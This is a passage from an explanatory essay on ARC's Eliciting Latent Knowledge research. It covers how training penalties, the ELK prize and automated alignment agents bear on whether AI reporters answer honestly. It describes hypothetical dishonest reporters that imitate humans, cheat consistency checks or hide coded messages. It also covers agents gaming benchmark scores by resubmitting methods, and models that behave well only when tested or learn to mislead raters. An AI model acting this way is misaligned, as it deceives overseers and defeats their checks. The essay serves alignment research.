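| Ordinary human simulator | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Human simulator that memorises a predictor with a 5,000-unit description | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Human simulator that memorises a predictor with a 100-unit description | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |

If the predictor needs a long description, the new penalty solves the problem that defeated the complexity penalty. The breaker finds a plausible story of failure only in the last row.

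The researchers say the question isn't completely settled. Besides the laws of physics, a good predictor needs information about which arrangements of atoms are likely to be in the room at the start, and some of those arrangements are people. Its description would therefore have to include all its information about human psychology, which can't be short. They still doubt that the penalty can solve ELK, because both reporters already capture how people answer questions, so the human part of the predictor's description gives neither an advantage. The direct translator would have to make up the difference on the rest of the description, which could still be short.

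### Penalising inconsistent answers

So far, the developers have judged each answer separately. They could also run the predictor on many situations and look for patterns in the answers. Suppose two plans have almost identical actions and videos, but the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering in the obvious case and denies it in the other, it may be reporting only what a person would notice.

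Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Suppose a plan repeatedly reads one place in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, and puts the chance of tampering that makes the diamond look safe at 49 per cent. A person can see the repeated reading but doesn't know what it does, and puts that chance at 1 per cent. Both also give a 1 per cent chance that the vault really stops the thief. In total, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50 per cent chance of looking safe, and the person gives it about 2 per cent.

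The human simulator takes its videos from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in half of them. It then explains each of those videos as a person would, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely explanations, either of which is enough by itself. It therefore reports tampering about 25 per cent of the time and a successful defence about 25 per cent of the time. It hardly ever reports both, although two unrelated events with those frequencies would happen together about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49 per cent of the time and a successful defence 1 per cent of the time, without this pattern. Developers could penalise a reporter whenever the pattern appears.

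A dishonest reporter now needs a story that is consistent across situations, and it may not know which other situations the developers will choose. Answering honestly might therefore be the easiest way to pass. The researchers compare this to the result in complexity theory that a weak examiner can check many more claims by questioning two experts who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two would have to invent the same false story separately.

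The breaker has to show that a reporter could cheat, and that cheating would take less computation than answering honestly. In the memory example, the reporter could hide the pattern by starting with the human simulator's answers and adjusting them until tampering and successful defence appeared together more often. The researchers suspect that some way to cheat always exists. Otherwise consistency alone would be enough to find the truth, but in practice people also have to prefer the simpler of several consistent explanations.

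To do this with little computation, it needs to identify where the person's expectations are wrong without running the enormous predictor many times. The breaker supposes that an intermediate-sized model exists. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N, a model of size 2N might reveal many of the person's errors while using almost no computation compared with the predictor.

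Christiano and colleagues call their general argument "very far from watertight". They think it is quite possible that some consistency check would make direct translation take much less computation than cheating, which would be another way to make the computation-time penalty work. But they point out that a cheat could look more consistent than the direct translator, because a person's own beliefs contain systematic errors, and they have very little idea whether this would make the approach fail.

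The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers the related hope that covert tampering resembles tampering people can see, perhaps because both exploit the same unknown facts about physics. A breaker can suppose that the two have nothing in common that a person could recognise. That assumption would also defeat a check based on pairs of similar plans, but it wouldn't remove the strange pattern in the memory example.

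### How one bad reporter defeats so many proposals

Each counterexample in this series gave the builder something specific to fix. The original human simulator knew only what an observer would notice, so the developers brought in an operator. The breaker's reply relied on facts that no human knows, so the next step was to teach people more. The complexity penalty was weak because it penalized complicated translations, and the penalty for working with many predictors came with a reason to penalize them less. A researcher who had just rejected the first method as "unsafe" would have had much less idea what to try next.

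The breaker, by contrast, rarely needed a completely new idea. Almost every bad reporter was a human simulator with one addition, such as a more thorough search or a test of the predictor's identity. The Alignment Research Center calls the general strategy "get what you train for". Whatever loss the builder chooses, the breaker imagines a model that picks its answers to minimise that loss, then asks whether the model could do so without being honest.

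The same approach worked on many of the 197 entries to a prize that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in early 2022. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the video stays the same. A human simulator can pass this test by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose between explanations that fit the video. Others proposed detecting a human simulator by checking whether it could easily be adapted to predict human behaviour. The breaker answered with a human simulator scrambled too thoroughly for anyone to adapt.

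This makes a breaker very fast, but it also means that many of the rejections share an assumption. They assume that the human simulator takes so much less computation than the direct translator that it still takes less after the breaker has added whatever the simulator needs to pass the latest check. If that were false, many of the counterexamples would fail.

The Alignment Research Center also asks for methods that work when all of the breaker's other assumptions are true at once, or for an argument that some of them are impossible or contradict each other. For example, the predictor has to be far larger than the human model but have a shorter description. A simulation of atoms seems to meet both conditions, but the builder can object that the predictor also has to know about people. So even a builder who can't defeat any of the counterexamples separately may be able to show that no plausible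 world contains them all.

Christiano and colleagues became more hopeful as the rounds went on. At first they thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. By the end, several of their penalties could do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. In a later review posted under the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, a reader wrote that ELK was still an open problem as far as they knew.

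## Screening many proposals at once

The main practical argument for the paper test is that it lets researchers screen many proposals quickly. Christiano and colleagues write that they can "test" (their quotation marks) many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. They also like working on paper because current models may be too weak to show the problems they worry about.

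The claim is easy to believe for one precisely specified method. Judging a loosely defined approach can take much longer, as Christiano found with amplification. The time saved therefore depends partly on how many methods a researcher can reject together.

### How one counterexample removes a family

A counterexample usually depends on only some of a method's details, so it also applies to any other method that shares them, including ones nobody has proposed yet.

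For example, prize entrants proposed several ways to detect a human simulator by finding its model of how people think. They could train a second AI to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, measure how much they had to alter the reporter before it predicted people well, or compare the reporter's structure with that of a model built to predict people. All of these methods need the reporter's model of people to be recognisable or reusable. The scrambled human simulator described earlier has a model of people that is neither, so ARC could reject all of them at once.

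Other families of proposals are harder to rule out. Several people proposed limiting how much of the predictor's internal activity the reporter can read, because an honest reporter should need to read different parts of it than a human simulator would. If the reporter chooses what to read in each case, ARC can reuse the story of the rigged camera, in which the predictor computes what people will believe before it computes what is true. The builder can avoid this by fixing in advance which variables the reporter may read for each question. ARC responds with a predictor that keeps a list of sentences about the world, in whatever order it happens to infer them. Nobody can say beforehand where in the list the fact about the diamond will be, so an honest reporter limited to fixed variables couldn't find it. The builder then has to let the reporter choose what to read again, which makes the proposal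 fail in the rigged camera story.

### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to play the builder and offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. The contest attracted 197 proposals and is probably the largest trial of the paper test so far. The AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest for alignment work, drew 99 entries over four rounds, according to figures on LessWrong.

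Entrants could win a prize in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s ELK contest without solving ELK. ARC published a list of known counterexamples and promised $5,000 for any proposal that handled all of them, so that a breaker would have to add something new to the test case. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered if the proposal looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample, which later entries also had to handle. The list of counterexamples could therefore grow during the contest, as it does in the builder and breaker's game.

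The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged an early batch of 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. In the final results, ARC announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, which went to about one proposal in six, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

ARC sorted the proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them. Fewer than twenty strategies covered about 90 per cent of the entries, or roughly 177 proposals. The table describes four of them.

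| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward the reporter when its answers help another AI with a task | Honest answers contain useful information in a simple form | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
| Penalise the reporter if its answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little | A human simulator's answer flips when a trick becomes just too quick for the camera to catch | The predictor stores sentences, so adding "not" barely changes its state but describes a very different world |
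| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A reporter that starts out honest should need only small updates to stay honest | The predictor starts to use a completely new way of modelling the world, and an honest reporter needs a whole new translation for it |
| Compress the predictor's state until nobody could reconstruct the video from it | The reporter has less to go on when it guesses what people will believe | The compressor works out what people would believe and keeps only that |

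The first of these ideas was by far the most popular, accounting for 16 of the 29 entries that ARC credits by name under its main families. In the simplest version, the reporter can pass a message to the other AI by changing its wording but not its meaning. ARC thought a reporter could essentially always do this, so it gave these entries only an honourable mention.

Better versions restricted the reporter to a few possible answers and checked the answers against each other. To defeat these, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in facts that people can't check and that don't affect any other answer, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so these entries won prizes. Unlike a plain list of rejections, the awards give a rough idea of how much a breaker has to assume to defeat each method.

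The rejections also varied in strength. ARC's counterexample to the compression idea requires a computation that ARC wasn't sure any reporter could do, and ARC thought compression did make a dishonest reporter's job harder. Compression would be a reasonable place to start for someone trying to rescue a rejected idea.

Most of the contest entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, though several contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to it. ARC admitted that it had underestimated how similar the entries would be. No prize in the final results was above $20,000. ARC had also meant the contest to teach people its way of working, and one of the winners, Jacob Hilton, is now its vice-president of research.

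ARC published the results on 9 March, about three weeks after the deadline. That was impressively fast, but ARC had already found most of the counterexamples while writing its report on ELK, and a team starting on a new problem would have to find its own first. ARC says it made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. The contest is good evidence that researchers can screen proposals quickly, but it provides very little evidence about how often they reject a good one, because nobody knows how many of the 197 methods would have worked.

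### What screening saves

A hypothetical example shows why both matter. Suppose a team has 200 ideas, 2 of which would work. Testing an idea on paper takes 2 days, and implementing it takes 90. The paper test passes 5 per cent of the bad ideas and half of the good ones.

Testing all 200 ideas on paper takes 400 days. On average, 9.9 of the 198 bad ideas pass, along with 1 of the 2 good ones. Implementing those 10.9 ideas takes another 981 days. The table compares this with some alternatives.

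| Approach | Days on paper | Days implementing | Total days | Working methods found, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implement everything | 0 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 2 |
| Screen first | 400 | 981 | 1,381 | 1 |
| Implement 15 ideas chosen at random | 0 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 0.15 |
| Screen with a test that rejects every good idea | 400 | 891 | 1,291 | 0 |

Screening loses a good idea but saves more than 16,000 days, or about 45 years of one person's work. It also does much better than choosing proposals at random when both take about the same time.

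How much time screening saves depends on how long implementation takes. If one implementation takes *D* days, screening takes 400 + 10.9*D* days and implementing everything takes 200*D* days, so screening is quicker only if *D* is more than about 2.1. But screening finds half as many working methods, so it takes less time per working method only if *D* is more than about 4.5.

In the last row of the table, the team works for 1,291 days and gets nothing. That is the lowest total, so this test would look like the best one if speed were the only measure. A worst-case test could plausibly give this result if the good ideas work because of some regularity in real networks that the breaker refuses to assume.

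Rejecting whole families saves more time, but one mistake can reject several good ideas. Suppose 180 of the ideas fall into 18 families of ten, and the team tests each family once. It needs only 38 paper tests, which take 76 days. If the team has an even chance of rejecting each of the two good ideas, it loses both 25 per cent of the time when it judges them separately, but 50 per cent of the time when they belong to the same family and it judges them together.

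### When experiments become cheap

Ninety days is a reasonable guess for how long a person needs to write code, collect data and train a model. AI agents can now do some of this work in less than an hour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well such agents do alignment research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

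The researchers picked ten known faults in AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' work.

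The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one benchmark got zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

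Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But that restriction makes the human results more interesting here, because the human researchers were working much as someone does on paper. For three of the seven faults, none of their ideas scored above zero while also passing the check on general abilities. Experienced people are apparently not very good at predicting which method will work on a small model, at least when the model can train for only half an hour.

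An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore costs at most $960, or about $6 for each of the 150 methods, not counting the graphics processors. A paper test that took a researcher two eight-hour days would cost $2,400, so screening the ideas on paper first would be a waste of money for faults like these.

The results have some weaknesses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the study, that scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by around 10 to 12 points for half of them. The check on general abilities could miss a drop of that size, so a developer who wanted a competitive method would need to look more closely. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope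 of a luckier score, though the researchers never reported a method that an agent had cheated on.

### What a cheap experiment leaves open

An experiment on a current model can show that a method fails the worst-case test, but not that it passes. If the method produces a dangerous model in the laboratory, the failure is clearly plausible. If the method does well, the result covers only the kinds of networks that today's training produces, while the test on paper also covers networks that are far more capable or that learn something different.

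ELK is especially hard to study with experiments. If a benchmark contains only questions that people can answer, the direct translator and the human simulator can both get full marks, however many experiments the agents run. Chen and colleagues give ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, and they chose their ten faults partly because benchmarks for them already exist.

Christiano has a similar worry about training models to do well in tests of their behaviour. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that developers can penalise bad behaviour in the situations they create, but may end up with a model that still seeks reward and tries harder to avoid the penalty. A model that aimed to be deployed as widely as possible would also behave well in every evaluation. Chen and colleagues tested their methods on unseen questions and in open-ended conversations, which guards against models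 that merely learn one benchmark, but not against a model that recognises any kind of test.

Experiments may not stay easy to run either. In their blog version, Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models, so the agents have nothing to improve. Other faults may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, and researchers might need many long runs to see them reliably. Those experiments could easily take longer than 2.1 days, the point at which screening starts to save time in the invented example. The paper test is therefore likely to remain useful for the failures that take longest to produce in a laboratory and for those that no current model can show.

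### Letting AI agents run the paper test

If AI agents can do experiments, they might also play the breaker, but it is hard to know whether they do it well. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. He hopes that doing a great deal of this work would help people automate "conceptual alignment research" safely. The paper test is mostly conceptual, since the breaker usually has to judge what is plausible. The exceptions are cases such as the Game of Life, where researchers can write out the two reporters as programs and compare them.

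*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, explains how this could go wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. Geoffrey Irving, the former colleague who worried less than Christiano about amplification, is a co-author. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of its examples is deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, which is the purpose of a paper test.

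They expect AI systems' mistakes on these tasks to be harder to catch than human ones. Developers train the systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Some will also look unlike any a human researcher would make. Later experiments usually expose a bad judgement in physics, as they did with the aether, the invisible medium that physicists once thought carried light. But people working on alignment might discover their mistake only after deploying a dangerous AI.

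Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI systems with the same training are likely to make correlated errors. Suppose each of five breakers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw. The chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000 if their mistakes are independent, but could still be 1 in 5 if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots. A search by a thousand copies that finds no counterexample might therefore be hardly more reassuring than a search by one.

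An AI breaker would still be useful if people treated its two possible answers differently. When it finds a failure story, a person can ask for details and look for contradictions before deciding whether to reject the proposal. A persuasive story might mislead them into rejecting a good proposal, but they at least have something to examine. When the breaker reports that it found nothing, they have no evidence beyond that report that it searched well.

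ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano is hiring someone to automate as much of their technical work as possible. But he thinks conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" even while AI speeds up everything else.

An AI breaker may help more by rejecting more bad ideas than by working faster. In the invented example, an instant test would save the team 400 days. A two-day test that passed only 2.5 per cent of the bad ideas, and still passed half of the good ones, would save about 446 days.

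## Why the test can reject a proposal that would work

Researchers using the paper test reject a training method if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, but developers need to know whether it will fail on the networks people actually build. A method that fails in some plausible world can still work in ours because of how real networks learn. The Alignment Research Center openly accepts the risk of missing such methods so that it can consider many ideas quickly.

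### The logic of the blind spot

Researchers accept a proposal when they conclude that it is safe in every plausible world. If they are right, it is also safe in the actual world, because the actual world is plausible. They reject a proposal if they find even one plausible world in which it is unsafe. Unless that happens to be the actual world, they can't conclude from this whether the proposal would be safe in practice.

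A worst-case researcher also makes no distinction between a proposal that would fail in a thousandth of the plausible worlds and one that would fail in almost all of them, and rejects both.

The test can wrongly reject a proposal that depends on a regularity that nobody has established yet, or that people have seen in today's networks but don't trust to last. Established knowledge about how networks learn limits this problem, because a story is plausible only if it contradicts nothing that people know. For example, ARC's breaker already throws out the model that answers "banana" in 2022, because standard training techniques would rule it out.

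Suppose a company trains a network to predict the gauge readings on a dam, then trains it to answer the question "Is the wall cracked?" As with the SmartVault's reporter, the network could fit the training examples perfectly either by answering honestly or by imitating what an engineer would conclude from the gauges. The developers penalise complexity, so the network learns whichever method takes fewer adjustable numbers.

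| How the network keeps track of the wall | Honest answers | Imitation of engineers | Training produces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In terms close to an engineer's, including cracks | 1,000 | 50,000 | Honest answers |
| In terms that no engineer would recognise | 80,000 | 50,000 | Imitation |

In the second row, the network fails to report any crack that an engineer couldn't infer from the gauges. The breaker describes this case, and because nobody can show that it is impossible, the builder has to give up the method. If every network built in practice behaves like the one in the first row, the company has rejected a method that would always have worked. It would have rejected the method even if it had been 99 per cent sure that networks would behave that way.

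Nobody knows which row is more realistic, but *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* gives a reason to worry about the second. A network needs a complete map from its internal language to ours to answer honestly, while an imitator can treat the question as a string of characters and look up its own prediction of what a person would reply. Honesty therefore looks more complicated when considered alone. But a network that has already learned a lot about the world and language may contain much of the map, and it is an open question whether that makes honesty the simpler option.

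### How far the search can narrow

A team that wrongly rejects a proposal loses one method or one family of methods. A series of wrong rejections can do more harm, because every new proposal has to survive all the failure stories collected so far. This is why Alex Turner complained, in the discussion of *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, that the game narrows the search too much.

Suppose a team has rejected five simple methods because of five independent dangers, each with a 30 per cent chance of being real. It now considers only methods that handle all five, although the chance that all five are real is about 1 in 400. Such a method would still be safe if only one danger were real, but it would probably be more complicated than necessary, and the team might never find it.

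In Turner's example, developers first train an agent to predict and imitate, then reward it for approaching diamonds. The breaker objects that the agent might come to pursue the reward itself and tamper with it. Turner conjectured that a network with this history would represent how training works in general but not the details of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen whatever part of the network already recognises diamonds. Once that part was earning the reward, training would have little left to correct, so a part that aimed at the reward itself might never develop.

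He admitted that this argument could fail, but he argued that people can reduce their uncertainty about it. For example, they could find the internal concepts that drive the agent's early decisions and watch how rewards change them. If developers had to choose a method tomorrow, they should add up the probabilities as they stand. But researchers who have time to learn more don't need to treat their present ignorance as a reason to look for another method.

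Demski replied that the builder can contest each danger, and that he thinks of the game as a search through a tree of possibilities. A counterexample makes one branch look less promising, but researchers who get stuck on the other branches should return to it. If they never do, they have mistaken a counterexample for a final refutation, and Demski saw no reason why the game should lead them to make that mistake.

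This defends Demski's probabilistic version well but ARC's less well, because under ARC's rules a builder who can say only that the danger is unlikely loses the round. A worst-case researcher can still go back to a rejected branch, but the rules don't specify which one to try first.

Turner and Demski also disagreed about how training would shape the diamond agent. Demski thought that a large enough network, in its random starting state, would already contain small parts that follow the unwanted rule as well as the wanted one, so training would have to push specifically towards the wanted rule. Turner answered that networks first learn simple features, such as detectors for edges in an image, and that these influence what they learn next. He thought the agent might eventually model its training and even deceive people, but not at the start, when its aims are forming.

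Demski thought the disagreement depended on simplicity. If somebody had a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out networks that model their own training, he would consider the problem of deceptive models basically solved. As far as he knew, everyone who had tried to argue that simplicity could do this had failed, though he didn't think the idea was obviously wrong. A worst-case researcher can fairly reject the diamond agent on this basis, but somebody might one day discover a fact about learning that undermines the rejection.

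### Burns's case for relying on structure

Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, argues that researchers should look for such facts first. His 2022 post *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* accompanies the paper named in its title (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). He worries that much theoretical alignment work is ungrounded or intractable, and that much experimental work won't carry over to superhuman models. The problem he works on is close to ELK, but he doesn't assume the worst case. He suspects that using regularities that deep learning happens to produce will be very helpful, and possibly necessary.

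He has several reasons to think that networks represent truth in a usable way. Networks learn internal features that help with their task, and truth should help a language model because a passage full of true statements will probably continue with more of them. Features also tend to take simple forms. For example, some language systems represent each word as a list of numbers, and if you take the list for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", you land close to "queen". Truth also follows logical rules that few other features do, such as that the negation of a true statement is false. Researchers might therefore find a network's signal for truth by searching for something that follows these rules, without labels showing which statements are true.

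The obvious objection is that the search might find a signal for what people believe, which obeys much the same rules as the signal for what the model believes. Burns expects this by default, but he also expects a capable model to use only a few such signals, so developers could find them all and then tell them apart. On questions that no person can answer, the signal for human opinion should stay near 50 per cent, while the signal for the model's own view should be near 0 or 100. Developers could then use the model's signal to check whether the diamond is still in the SmartVault, even when faked footage would make a person confident of the wrong answer.

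A breaker could reply that the model might have a third signal for what the best-informed people would conclude, which would be confident about many of the same questions. Or it might have knowledge that it never connects to sentences. Burns takes the second possibility seriously and compares such a model to MuZero, a game-playing AI whose superhuman concepts have no link to language. He thinks developers could probably fix this by changing how they train or prompt the model, but a worst-case researcher would want to know how.

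Burns also has to explain why an experiment on a present-day model is evidence about a superhuman one. His answer is to favour methods that use no human labels. People can't label questions that are too hard for them, so a method that needs labels runs into trouble on those questions. A method without labels doesn't have this built-in limit, so its success on ordinary questions is better evidence about hard ones. But he admits that present models may represent only what a person would say is true. An experiment could therefore succeed by finding that signal, even if the signal for the model's own view doesn't exist yet.

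A commenter who was also working on ELK thought labels mattered less than Burns suggested, because with or without them, most of these methods work only if the truth is simple enough to read out of the network. If the truth lay along a single direction in the network's internal activity, answering honestly would be much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies ARC's breaker describes, which is the situation in the first row of the dam example.

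Burns put the chance that future models represent truth in a suitable way at about 75 to 80 per cent, including cases where developers first have to adjust the training or prompting. The commenter thought it more likely than not that telling the truth is simpler than the alternatives, at least for some time after models pass human level. The commenter even said that something "kind of crazy" would have to happen for all of Burns's approaches to fail, and called the focus on such failures a subtle decision about method.

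These are two people's hunches, but they suggest the loss could be serious. If they are right, researchers who require a method to work in the worst case are turning down methods that would probably work on the first systems beyond human level. A later reviewer of the post was less hopeful about this particular technique, which had proved unreliable. Wen, Ankner and colleagues have since reported, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a new label-free algorithm that competes with human labels on some tasks. The reviewer also thought that ELK was really hard in the worst case, and that people have to run experiments to measure how well a simple signal matches the truth in ordinary cases.

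### ARC's defence of its test cases

Christiano and colleagues grant that real networks are messier than a Bayes net, but they think a messy predictor will probably do something like Bayes-net inference among other things, so a solution to ELK would have to work for that kind of inference anyway.

It seems likely that networks do a kind of Bayesian inference, but the breaker's counterexamples also require the predictor's concepts to be very different from ours, which doesn't follow. If the predictor's Bayes net had variables for "diamond" and "thief", an honest reporter could read them. Christiano and colleagues tried several other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them. This is good evidence that they weren't misled by the choice of Bayes nets, but much weaker evidence about how far a real network's concepts will be from a person's.

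Christiano adds that he hasn't seen any alignment scheme that works because of complexity. Turner and Burns could agree, because they expect order in real networks to help, not complexity. They expect simple features to form early and truth to lie along a direction that people can find. A Bayes net with arbitrary variables has none of this order, so a builder can object that the test case lacks relevant structure as well as being too simple.

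ARC also finds it odd that a method should work with a messy predictor and fail with a tidy one, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie. But the builder and breaker already agree that an honest reporter could exist. They disagree about whether training would find it, which depends on how it compares with the alternatives, and simplifying the test case can change that comparison. The person in ARC's example reasons with a compact Bayes net, which may make them unrealistically easy for a dishonest reporter to imitate. However, a real predictor probably has to predict people's behaviour already, and a dishonest reporter could reuse that part of it. ARC thinks a messier predictor would, if anything, make honesty harder. That may be right, but finding the opposite result odd isn't enough to show this.

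Christiano distinguishes between understanding some part of a large, messy network and understanding every part. Suppose people have a 99.9 per cent chance of understanding each part of a network, independently of the others. They would have about a 37 per cent chance of understanding all of a network with 1,000 parts, and about a 0.005 per cent chance of understanding all of one with 10,000 parts. But if the chance were only 1 per cent for each part, they would still almost certainly understand at least one part of the 1,000-part network.

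A builder should therefore say how much of the network has to be well behaved. A larger network makes the developers' task harder if they need to understand all of it, but it might even help if they need only one dependable signal for truth. The breaker can reply that a signal might be right about almost everything and still miss the one fact that a dangerous plan depends on. The players can then argue about whether that signal is dependable, which is a narrower question than whether the whole network is understandable.

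Christiano and colleagues intend to move on to messier systems once they have solved the simple cases, and they expect to need experiments by then. This order makes sense for a method meant to work on any network. But a method that depends on a regularity of real networks will fail in the simple cases, where the regularity is missing, so researchers will reject it before running the experiments that could have shown it works.

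### Two hopes about honest reporting

According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment in practice seem to hold one of two hopes.

Some people hope that getting an AI to report what it knows will turn out to be easy, however intelligent the AI is. Training on easy questions might generalise to hard ones, or people might learn to read networks' internals well enough, so that the mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours never causes real trouble. A failure story can't refute this hope, because an optimist can grant that the failure is possible and still expect it not to happen. But the optimist can use the story to decide what to measure. Someone relying on training with easy questions should check whether a network's concepts become harder to translate as networks grow, and whether answering honestly becomes more complicated than imitation.

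Others expect the problem to be real for superintelligent systems but hope that people can manage without those for a while. Developers would train weaker systems with methods such as debate, and perhaps inspect them for signs of deception. These systems would then help people reach a safer position, for instance by solving alignment. Someone with this hope can accept all of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rejections and dispute only how soon they matter. ARC itself acknowledges that practitioners may adapt before the failures become catastrophic.

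This plan needs a system that is capable enough to help and still weak enough to check, but in Ofer's failure story about assistants, no such system exists. Rejecting proposals on paper is useful for this plan too. Christiano and colleagues think knowing where ELK fails would show how far to trust debate and similar methods, and when it is unsafe to train an AI on a subtask based only on its final results.

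Nobody they had spoken to was willing to leave the problem unsolved for good. In their example, people would have to trust AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania without being able to tell whether the factory was making tiny drones to kill everyone. They want a worst-case solution so that nobody has to hope that honesty is easy or that a stopgap will be enough. Until there is one, a developer who brings back a rejected method should say which hope they are relying on. A developer who thinks honesty is easy needs evidence about how networks represent the world. One who wants a stopgap needs to decide how capable a system can become before they stop using the method.

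### Keeping a record of rejections

A team that uses the paper test should write down why it rejected each proposal and what fact about real models would change that decision. If the team writes only "unsafe", nobody can later tell whether a method has a basic design fault or fails only if networks learn in an unusual way. The notes should also make clear that a failure story is a possibility. "This could fail if" is less likely to mislead people than "this fails because". Demski says he could easily forgive a reader of the alignment literature for concluding that researchers are confident AI systems will tamper with their rewards.

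Some of the rejections described so far could be recorded like this:

| Rejected proposal | What the failure story assumes | What would reopen the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalise complex reporters | Translating the predictor's concepts is more complicated than imitating a person | Honest translation stays simpler than imitation as models grow |
| Penalise slow reporters | Imitating a person well enough for training doesn't take too much computation | Training questions that are slow to answer by imitation and quick to answer honestly |
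| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A very capable predictor can have a short description | Capable predictors turn out to need long descriptions |
| Reward an agent for approaching diamonds | The agent comes to aim at the reward itself | Early training reliably produces an aim about diamonds, and later training leaves it in place |
| Search for plans whose predicted videos people rate highly | The predictor understands events that the raters can't see | Raters can follow every plan the system is able to find |

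Unlike the others, the system in the last row does exactly what its developers designed it to do, so it would still fail once it could outwit the raters, whatever researchers discovered about what gradient descent tends to find. The third row is probably the most worth reconsidering. Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in its penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they say is apparently the typical case.

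Before it sees any results, the team should also record how much evidence would be enough to reverse the verdict. One success on a small model shouldn't reverse a verdict about very large ones. For the first row, the team would want to compare honesty with imitation at several model sizes and see whether the gap is closing. If honesty is simpler by a factor of ten in a small model, five in a larger one and two in the next, the results support the breaker even though honesty was simpler at every size.

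Several rejections may depend on the same assumption, so it helps to sort the record by assumption as well as by proposal. For example, evidence that human simulators need more computation than the breaker supposes would reopen many of ARC's rejections at once, so a team that can run only one experiment should consider looking for that evidence.

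## How rejected proposals have fared on real models

Developers trained their systems with human feedback even though it fails the paper test, and other researchers tried small versions of several other rejected ideas. Few of them set out to check ARC's verdicts, so their results need some interpretation. A success on a current model can't overturn a worst-case verdict, but enough successes would suggest that the test rules out useful methods. If a method failed the way the breaker's story describes, that would suggest the story is more than just possible.

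### Human feedback in practice

Developers use a version of human feedback called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has become the most popular way to finish training a language model. People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to imitate their ratings. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Unlike Christiano's version, RLHF doesn't involve predicting videos or searching through plans, but the score still depends on how an answer looks to a person, which is the weakness the breaker's story relied on.

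RLHF's popularity is consistent with its rejection on paper, because the breaker never claimed that human feedback would fail on weak models. Experiments can test whether training on ratings already produces answers that look right but are wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two models with about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers already had the correct answers, so they could count the judges' mistakes.

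The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they simulated a human rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

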